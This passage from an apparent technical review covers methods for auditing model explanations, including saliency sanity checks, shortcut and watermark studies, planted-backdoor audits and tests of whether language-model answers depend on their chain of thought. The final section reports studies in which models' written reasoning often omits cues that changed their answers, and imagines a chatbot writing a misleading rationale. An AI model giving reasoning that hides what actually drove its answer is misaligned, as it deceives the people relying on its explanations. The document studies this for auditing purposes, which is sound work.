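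In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. The original test is the special case with only the natural task.

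They then designed tasks in which a trained model should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In the first, the model had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one model had to classify the digit while another had to classify the shape. The third used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. Guided BackProp passed on all of these tasks, since its maps for trained models highlighted the relevant object and clearly differed from those for random models.

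Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that Guided BackProp always ignores the model. They accept the principle behind the test, that an explanation which doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging it. The original failures also still hold for the tasks on which they occurred, so a Guided BackProp map of ordinary digits is poor evidence that a network has learned anything. But those failures don't justify a general ban on the method. Yona and Greenfeld's objection doesn't address the label test.

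Passing the weight test can also be misleading. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uncorrelated random noise gets nearly the best possible score when the test uses SSIM, because SSIM contains a factor that is close to zero when two maps are unrelated. They also show why a good explanation should sometimes stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If no information about a patch of grass gets through the lower layers, the output can't depend on that grass whatever weights the upper layers have, so the grass should score zero before and after. When they blurred parts of images, Guided BackProp's scores predicted the change in output much better than the plain gradient's did.

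In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four explanation methods on three networks that locate objects in images, and found that the results depended more on the network than on the method. Guided BackProp did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains none of the units at which the method alters the gradient. The method therefore returned the ordinary gradient.

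The result of a randomisation test also depends on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the top-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks lie in different places.

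*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, compares the trained model's explanations with those of random models. As a reference point, it also compares the random models' explanations with each other. The trained model's explanations were always less similar to the random models' explanations than those were to each other. Pure noise would have made the two similarities equal, so the difference is evidence that training changed the explanations.

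Sarpong and Commey conclude that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Yona and Greenfeld's objection implies that passing is necessary only for tasks on which the right explanation should change. The tests are still worth running because some new methods do badly on them. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a network left the maps of one proposed method, SplitLRP, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

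### The watermark study

Auditors more often need to know whether a competent model has learned a shortcut than how it compares with a random network. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used an attribution method on a classifier of horse pictures, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on one class. Nobody had checked whether the map would also have highlighted the watermark for a model that had not learned the shortcut, yet many people took the result as proof that attribution maps reveal what a model has learned.

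Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran that check in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data set. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class carried it, so it did not help. In the third, no picture had one. They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starts per split, and tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the AUROC, also called the AUC.

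| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each class | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows the shortcut. These networks did best when the watermark predicted the class, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer did. The networks in the second row performed about equally well in all conditions.

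The researchers then applied five attribution methods to each test photograph with and without the watermark. Besides Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, they used Deconvolution, which resembles Guided BackProp, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. For each map they calculated

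RIW = average absolute score of a watermark pixel / average absolute score of a pixel in the whole image.

Without the watermark, the same region had an average RIW between 1.0 and 1.2. Every method gave the region clearly more importance when the watermark was present, whatever the network had learned. The next table gives the average RIW for watermarked images and includes, for comparison, an edge filter that uses no model.

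| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with watermark on half of each class | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. When they compared the first two groups of networks, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. An auditor who had only the RIW could therefore hardly tell whether the network had learned the shortcut. She could tell fairly well whether the image had a watermark, but she could see that by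 looking at the image.

The scores do depend somewhat on the network. When Clark and colleagues included the networks trained without watermarks, training explained 8% to 31% of the variation. But the watermark got the highest scores in those networks, which had no chance to learn the shortcut.

The researchers concluded that the scores mainly follow salience, meaning how much a part of the image stands out. To find out what kind of salience mattered, they inverted the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures stayed the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same region without it, as did Integrated Gradients for the first two groups of networks. These methods give more importance to pixels with large numerical values, and the inversion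 made the watermark's values small. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond to its edges.

In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the brightness of whole images. The performance of a network that had learned to use brightness fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures for every network, whether or not it had learned this shortcut. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave scores that rose for both darkened and brightened pictures, but only in networks trained with the shortcut, as a method should if it is to reveal one.

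The study used one standard type of network, the default settings of each method, and absolute scores, which discard the signs. In the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues, the signs of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the top layers were random, so signed scores might separate the networks better.

Some of the high scores may also reflect real dependence on the input. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the same photographs with watermarks mostly on the dogs. Only the watermarks differed, so they did affect these networks' outputs. A map that highlights the watermark therefore correctly marks something that affects the output, but a viewer would be wrong to infer that the network has learned a shortcut.

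### Suppressor variables

A feature that carries no information about the label can also improve a model's predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model can interpret it more accurately if the patient's age is also an input. Age doesn't predict the disease by itself, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from blood pressure, which does. A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor variable.

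Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this to two equations. Let z be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let η be noise that is independent of z. The model receives

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The function f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. A sick patient with η = 3 has x₁ = 4, and so does a healthy patient with η = 5. Only x₂ distinguishes them, although x₂ alone predicts z no better than chance.

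The gradient of f is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so it gives both features weights of the same size. Together, the two papers show that Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME, LRP, counterfactual explanations and permutation tests also assign importance to suppressors. The linear activation pattern does not, because it scores each feature by its covariance with the output. Here the output equals z, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

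Which answer is right depends on what importance means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. But for an audit of input dependence, the gradient gives the right answer, because the two patients above differ only in x₂ and receive different outputs.

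Haufe and colleagues nevertheless call the model in a similar example invariant to the suppressor, in the sense that a real change in η would also change x₁ and the two effects would cancel. A replacement test changes the recorded value of x₂ but keeps x₁ fixed, so the output changes.

This difference matters for protected attributes. Haufe and colleagues point out that sex or race may get a high score only because the model uses the attribute to remove its effect on other features. Even so, two people who differ only in the recorded attribute could get different decisions.

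To distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, an auditor can check whether the feature is associated with the label in the training data. In the watermark study's balanced data it wasn't, so if those networks used the watermark, they may have been subtracting it from the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it worse. But a lack of association doesn't prove that a feature is a suppressor, since neither bit of the exclusive-or is associated with the output on its own.

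### Comparing with a control model

An auditor should compare an explanation with the one that the same method gives for the same input on a control model known not to use the feature. The control should have the same architecture as the audited model. In the watermark study, Integrated Gradients gave an RIW of 1.85 for the networks that had learned the shortcut and 1.68 for the controls, which were trained on balanced data. Only the difference of 0.17 is evidence of the shortcut.

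A network trained without watermarks can be a poor control. In this study, such a network's output depended on the watermark, and its RIW was higher than that of the networks with the shortcut. An auditor who used it as the control would have wrongly concluded that those networks had no shortcut. Auditors should therefore first run a replacement test on the control to check whether its output depends on the watermark.

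*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) turned such comparisons into a score for attribution methods, using pairs of models for which the researchers knew in which model a feature mattered more. *Hide and Seek* (2026) instead trained models on data that contained an artificial shortcut at four different rates. As a model relies more on the shortcut, a sound method should give the real content of the image less importance. The paper's own method did this. Its importance scores for real content correlated with accuracy on clean images at 0.85 and 0.82 on the two data sets. For a rival method, PCBM, the correlation on the first data set was −0.84, because its scores for real content rose sharply when the model had stopped using that content.

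*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses two reference models to audit a third. In one test, the audited model learned to identify blond hair from 4,975 examples of blond women, 4,975 of men with other hair colours, and only 25 each of blond men and of women with other hair colours. One reference model, the control, learned the same task from nearly balanced data, and the other learned to recognise gender. For each model, the researchers ranked the regions of the image by their average attribution. They then removed from the other two rankings whatever the control's ranking could predict, and correlated what was left. A high correlation means that the audited model's ranking differs from the control's in much the same way as the gender model's does.

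Across faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. A probe would not have revealed this difference, because it could predict gender from the biased face model with an AUC of 0.98 and from a balanced one with 0.97. Finding information inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it. They caution that their control may itself contain some shortcut, so a low correlation doesn't show that the audited model is free of shortcuts.

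For language models, a useful control is one given only the input. Some tools explain a model's activations by having a second language model describe them in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or outperformed these tools on several sets of test questions. A correct answer to such questions is therefore no evidence that the tool has revealed anything about the model beyond its input.

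A control model helps only if the explanation method can detect the difference between the two models. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) compared explanations of normal models with explanations of models they had trained to behave abnormally, for example by planting a backdoor. The methods they tested could detect extreme abnormalities but did poorly on subtle ones, and they often failed to identify the images that triggered the abnormal behaviour.

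## Searching explanations for shortcuts nobody suspected

Most of the tests above check a feature the auditor already suspects. In principle, she could also use attribution maps to find a shortcut nobody had thought of, but so far they have mostly helped people who already knew what to look for.

### From clusters of maps to a test

A single map can miss a shortcut that is absent from the image the auditor chose. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps for a whole data set. The best-known case from that work is the horse classifier from the previous section, which relied on a watermark. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.

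Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain how SpRAy works. With a final step to confirm the result, the search goes as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image, usually with LRP.
2. Score the similarity of each pair of maps h₁ and h₂ as exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²). The score is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a rate set by σ.
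3. Group the maps so that similar ones are together.
4. Look at the images in small or odd groups and guess what they have in common.
5. Add or remove that feature and check whether the model's output changes.

Suppose each map divides ten points between the horse, the background and the corner. Two photographs have the maps (9, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0), and two others have (1, 1, 8) and (1, 0, 9). With σ = 2, the similarity is 0.78 within each pair and less than one millionth between the pairs. SpRAy puts these similarities in a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are nearly constant within a group of similar maps, and the second eigenvector has different values for the two pairs. Plotting the maps by these values puts the pairs at separate points, and an auditor who opened the second pair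 of photographs would see the watermark.

She would then have only a hypothesis. In the 2026 watermark study, maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, so step 5 is essential.

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites an earlier study of models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the models were just as accurate when the lungs were covered. Their accuracy must therefore have come from something outside the lungs, although this test doesn't show what it was.

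### Models with a planted shortcut

To find out whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand models sorted children's X-rays into five age groups. For one of these models, they added a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", to the training X-rays of children before puberty. For other models, they added a striped pattern to the training images of one class or blurred the backgrounds.

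They confirmed each shortcut by intervention. For a signal c linked to class j, the spurious score is

SC = P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

where x is an image without the signal. If a model puts 200 untagged X-rays in other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty group, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The spurious tag model therefore changed its answer to "pre-puberty" for more than 85% of such X-rays because of letters that have nothing to do with a child's age.

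The spurious score is a replacement test that also checks the direction of the change. Because of the gap between the thresholds, the study compares heavy reliance on a shortcut with almost none, while many real models probably fall in between.

The researchers tested three types of explanation. The first was attribution maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp. The second was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "has a tag", that the user defines with example images. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on the model's loss for a given test image.

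The paper defines three reliability measures for attribution maps, each of which uses SSIM to measure the similarity between two maps. It treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection | spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and a map that marks only the signal | high | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
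| Cause for Concern | spurious and normal models' maps of images without the signal | low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False Alarm | spurious and normal models' maps of images with the signal | low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

### Known and unknown, visible and invisible

When the auditor knows about a visible signal and chooses images that contain it, the maps highlight it, even for models that ignore it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal models resembled a perfect map of the tag slightly more (0.76) than those of the spurious models (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. For the blurred background, the maps were poor even when the researchers knew what to look for.

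TCAV detected the tag and the stripe with fewer false alarms when the researchers tested for them, but it had trouble with the blur. If the test image contained one of the three signals, more of the top-ranked training images did too, so the ranking detected all three. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose, which could reassure an auditor who didn't know about the shortcut.

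When the auditor didn't know about the spurious signal and looked only at ordinary images, none of the three types of explanation clearly revealed a problem. The TCAV scores for normal clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

The result for attribution maps is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods had a Cause for Concern score between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two models' maps did differ. Guided BackProp scored 0.75, which fits its tendency to give similar maps for different networks. To interpret that difference, an auditor would need to know how much maps differ between two normal models trained from different random starts. Even then, the maps would not show her a tag, because the X-rays don't have one.

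The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
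|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected a spurious model only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. Without a warning, all three types of explanation made people more cautious, lowering the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3. The influential images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they did not help people tell the two models apart.

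### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model.

For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. In theory, its average loss in bits is

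loss = 1 − D_JS + E[D_KL].

D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. The last term is the classifier's error. Because this error was often too large to ignore, Cardozo and colleagues define the Explainer Divergence Score as the classifier's accuracy. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

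| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. The classifier succeeded even on images that lacked the artefact and did not belong to the class linked to it. Its accuracy was at least 98% on maps of such 3D images, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that would alert a person.

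They also criticise the three reliability measures because a similarity score has no obvious zero point. In a test with artificial maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for detecting a known signal, but pure noise scored 0.965. Their own measure gave the noise 0.51, correctly indicating that it contained no information.

But the high scores may not mean that the maps show the shortcut. The artificial test included an ideal explanation, which marks the stripe only where the spurious model would use it. On stripe-free images from the other class, the ideal maps are the same for both kinds of model, and the classifier scored 0.49. Real maps of similar images scored far higher, so they must differ between the two kinds of model in some other way. Training on altered data may change a network's gradients everywhere, in which case the classifier would detect how a network was trained without showing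 which feature it relies on.

An auditor using this method would need the training data, or something close to it, and enough computing power to train dozens of reference models, some with the shortcut and some without. She would also need to guess the shortcut to plant it. The shortcut is unknown only in that the explained image need not contain it. She could train reference models for a long list of possible shortcuts, but the experiments used a separate classifier for each artefact, so they don't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect reliance on a hospital tag.

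She would also have to allow for false alarms. Suppose one model in ten has the shortcut, and the classifier is right 80% of the time both for models that have it and for models that don't. Of 100 models, it would flag 8 of the 10 with the shortcut and 18 of the 90 without it, so only 31% of the flagged models would have the shortcut. She would still have to test each flagged model by adding or removing the feature.

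### Clustering when the exceptions are rare

In their April 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. They made two versions of each of four data sets, with 1,000 images per version, and used a fifth set, of ovarian follicles, unchanged. In the version shown below for the first four sets, the shortcut agreed with the correct answer in 98% of images, which left ten exceptions per class, eight for training and two for validation. For each version, they trained a standard image classifier, measured its accuracy on each of the four combinations of class and shortcut, and averaged the results.

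| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average over four groups | Correct labels from SpRAy, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 82–100% |
| Smiling | opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 20–99% |
| Blond hair | gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | none usable |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | colour cast of each hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | usable for one class only |
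| Growth stage of follicles | follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 63–97% |

A model can score well on validation data while relying on a shortcut. The cancer model scored 99% when the hospital nearly always predicted the label, but barely beat guessing when each hospital supplied equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples.

SpRAy had to label the images by the value of the shortcut, and it did this reliably only for the bright and dark backgrounds. On four of the nine versions, the researchers could not get a full set of usable labels. In the smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have got the same results.

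Some of the clusters formed around features the researchers had not planned. In the cancer data, SpRAy separated out images with a black bar across them, which by chance appeared only in healthy samples. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions, but an auditor searching for unknown shortcuts would want to know about both. She would still have to test whether the model relies on them, for example by adding the black bar to cancerous samples, because an unusual image can produce an unusual map even if the model doesn't rely on the unusual feature.

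These conditions were harder than those in the original horse example. The data sets were small, and the faces all had a watermark that varied gradually in opacity. SpRAy may do better with more data and a mark that is either present or absent.

### Counterfactual images and corrected models

Attribution maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and can't highlight something absent, as Bender, Delzer and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). Their alternative, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to change a picture until the model's decision flips. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the model starts to classify a face as smiling when the watermark gets bolder but the mouth stays the same, the pair of images reveals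 the shortcut. The teacher needs to know what a smile looks like, but doesn't need to suspect the watermark beforehand.

CFKD then adds the misleading images to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the model. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five correction methods, CFKD gave the best average over the groups on six of the nine versions. However, the teacher in that comparison was another model, trained on balanced data that an auditor would rarely have. CFKD also failed to improve the model on one version of the cancer data. The researchers could not find out why, because judging the generated tissue images requires an expert.

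Correcting a model can help confirm that it relied on a shortcut. On the follicle data, four of the methods used labels for follicle size and were meant to reduce the model's reliance on it. All four raised the average over the groups, from 72.5% to between 76.6% and 82.7%, which supports the conclusion that the model had used size as a shortcut. A stricter check would also correct a copy of the model for an irrelevant feature, since further training alone might raise the average.

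Correction based on a poor diagnosis can make a model worse. One of these methods, RR-ClArC, penalises a model for responding to the shortcut. On the follicle data, it reached 79.8% with the true labels but only 68.8% with labels from SpRAy, which is worse than no correction. Small samples may explain part of such differences, because most validation sets contained only two exceptions per group, too few to choose reliably between corrected models.

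An auditor can also remove the suspected feature from the training data and retrain. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, put a watermark on every handwritten 6 in a training set. They broke the images into small strokes and removed those that overlapped most with the watermark. Models retrained on the result came within 0.7 percentage points of models trained on clean images, for all three kinds of watermark. The researchers specified where the watermark was, so the experiment tests how well the method removes a known shortcut, not whether it can find one.

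### Diagnosis from silence

Jouaiti and Ma looked for shortcuts in five collections of clinical speech in September 2026. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of one set of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the parts without speech, and on the full recording, then tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The fifth collection, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the classifiers identified the place of recording instead. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for one of three sets of audio features.

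| Collection | Task | Speakers | First second | No speech | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | place of recording | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

These partial-input baselines show that the parts of a recording without speech can help predict the label, but not that published models use them. The tests of benchmarks without their images have the same limit. The UCLASS result is the clearest, because background noise identifies the room better than the full recording does. If the patients in a study were recorded in one room and the healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could learn to tell the rooms apart.

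The evidence on illness is weaker. About 76% of the DAIC-WOZ participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with the same proportions. The actual score, with or without speech, was 0.74, which is only a little better. For TORGO, a fifth of the 15 speakers is three people, too few to support a conclusion about dysarthria. In MDVR-KCL, the score without speech was no better than guessing, which suggests that the classifier needed the voice. But the classifier scored 0.87 on the parts without speech when it used different features and the background noise was filtered out, so the first result isn't stable.

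Jouaiti and Ma also used Shapley values to look for the cause. For TORGO, these pointed to loudness, which depends on the microphone's settings and its distance from the speaker. They therefore adjusted all the recordings to the same average loudness. After retraining, the score without speech went from 0.90 to 0.92, and the most important features for full recordings were two other properties of the sound. Differences in overall loudness were thus not the only clue in the recordings. The original classifier may still have relied on them, because a retrained classifier can switch to another clue. To check, an auditor would have to run the original classifier on the adjusted recordings.

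## Whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning

An auditor can test whether a language model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, much as she tests any other part of an input. Once the model has written its reasoning, that text is part of what it computes its answer from, so she can keep the question fixed, replace the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The fluency of the reasoning is weak evidence that it produced the answer, since models also write fluent reasoning about images they never received.

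### Dependence on the question and on the reasoning

Let p(a | q, c) be the probability that a model gives answer a after question q and chain of thought c. For a given question, the answer depends on the reasoning if p(a | q, c) differs from p(a | q, c′) for some answer a and some chains c and c′.

A model's answer can depend fully on the question without depending on the written reasoning. For example, a model may arrive at 42 for 6 × 7, or 48 for 6 × 8, before it writes any explanation. If an auditor replaces the explanation with a row of dots, the model still gives the same answer. That answer may be good, but the explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached it. This matters more if a lender's chatbot decides to refuse an applicant because of her postcode and then writes an explanation about her income.

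A model can also form an answer early and still change it later. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model gives the answer if nothing intervenes but may drop it when the text supports another. An auditor therefore has to find out both whether the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer and whether different reasoning would change the answer.

### Removing and editing the reasoning

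The simplest test is to remove the reasoning, either by asking the model to answer immediately or by replacing the reasoning with dots. The auditor can also cut the reasoning short at various points and ask for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the reasoning as after all of it, the rest probably made no difference to the answer. A third test is to plant an error in one step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

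In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers changed when their written reasoning was cut short or had an error inserted. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and this dependence was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. It was greatest on two question sets, AQuA and LogiQA, possibly because the models did poorly on them without reasoning. On many tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

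Another test adds a biasing cue to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. The auditor checks whether the answer moves towards B and whether the reasoning mentions the remark. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such cues can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Anthropic later applied their method to reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Later papers summarise the results differently, but when a model used a cue, its reasoning mentioned the cue well under half of the time. Jo gives the range as 25% to 39%.

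A cue test measures whether the reasoning discloses an influence, not whether the answer depends on the reasoning. For example, an expert's remark favoring B might lead a model to write a biased argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. The reasoning would determine the answer without disclosing the remark's influence.

The effect of removing a model's written reasoning is hard to interpret because different ways of removing it give the model different inputs. In tests by Cox and colleagues, one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered 83.2% of logic questions correctly with reasoning and 72.4% without. Yet when the researchers replaced its reasoning with dots in 50 questions it had answered correctly, none of its answers changed. For the accuracy comparison, they had also removed the reasoning from the worked examples in the prompt, but they left it there for the dots test.

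Cutting a model's reasoning short can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the reasoning's content. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B as it decided, at each point in a group conversation, whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but filling the gap with neutral text of the same length changed even more, so the number of changes alone doesn't show how much the decisions depended on the content. Keeping the real first half of the reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest influence.

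They also trained the model with a reward for correct decisions that changed when its reasoning was cut short, but this did not measurably increase its dependence on the reasoning. One explanation they give is that a model can earn the reward by learning to depend on the presence of a block of reasoning, whatever it contains.

### The box-swap study

For most questions, nobody knows exactly what should follow from an edited reasoning step. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) avoids this problem with a task in which every step has one correct result. Xin gave 25 open models (one a compressed copy of another) an arrangement of four letters in four boxes and a list of 2 to 24 swaps. The models had to write the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement in the middle with a false one and let the model continue.

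| Step | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1: swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2: swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (planted) |
| 3: swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| 4: swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

A model that follows the edit ends with A C B D, while one that works from the question ends with A C D B. The two answers always differ, because different arrangements stay different when they go through the same swaps. With an edited sum, a later step may cancel the error.

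The next table shows results for some of the models. "Steps correct" is the share of unedited runs with no mistakes up to the point of the edit. Guessing the final arrangement succeeds 4.2% of the time.

| Model | Steps correct | Right without written steps, 4 or more swaps | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.2% | 4.8% | 91.3% |
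| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 3.9% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6% | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8% | 5.0% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 3.7% | 72.5% |

The smallest Qwen3 models followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time. These ranges cover the versions of each size before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On problems with four or more swaps, the larger models clearly needed the written steps. They did no better than guessing without them, while the largest were almost always right with them.

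The small models' low rates of following the edit do not show that they ignored their reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 models went back to the true sequence in only 3% to 4% of edited runs. They mostly wrote a third arrangement or no valid answer, because they couldn't do the swaps reliably. Across all 25 models, the rate of following the edit had a 0.99 correlation with the rate of getting the steps right, so the measure largely reflects ability.

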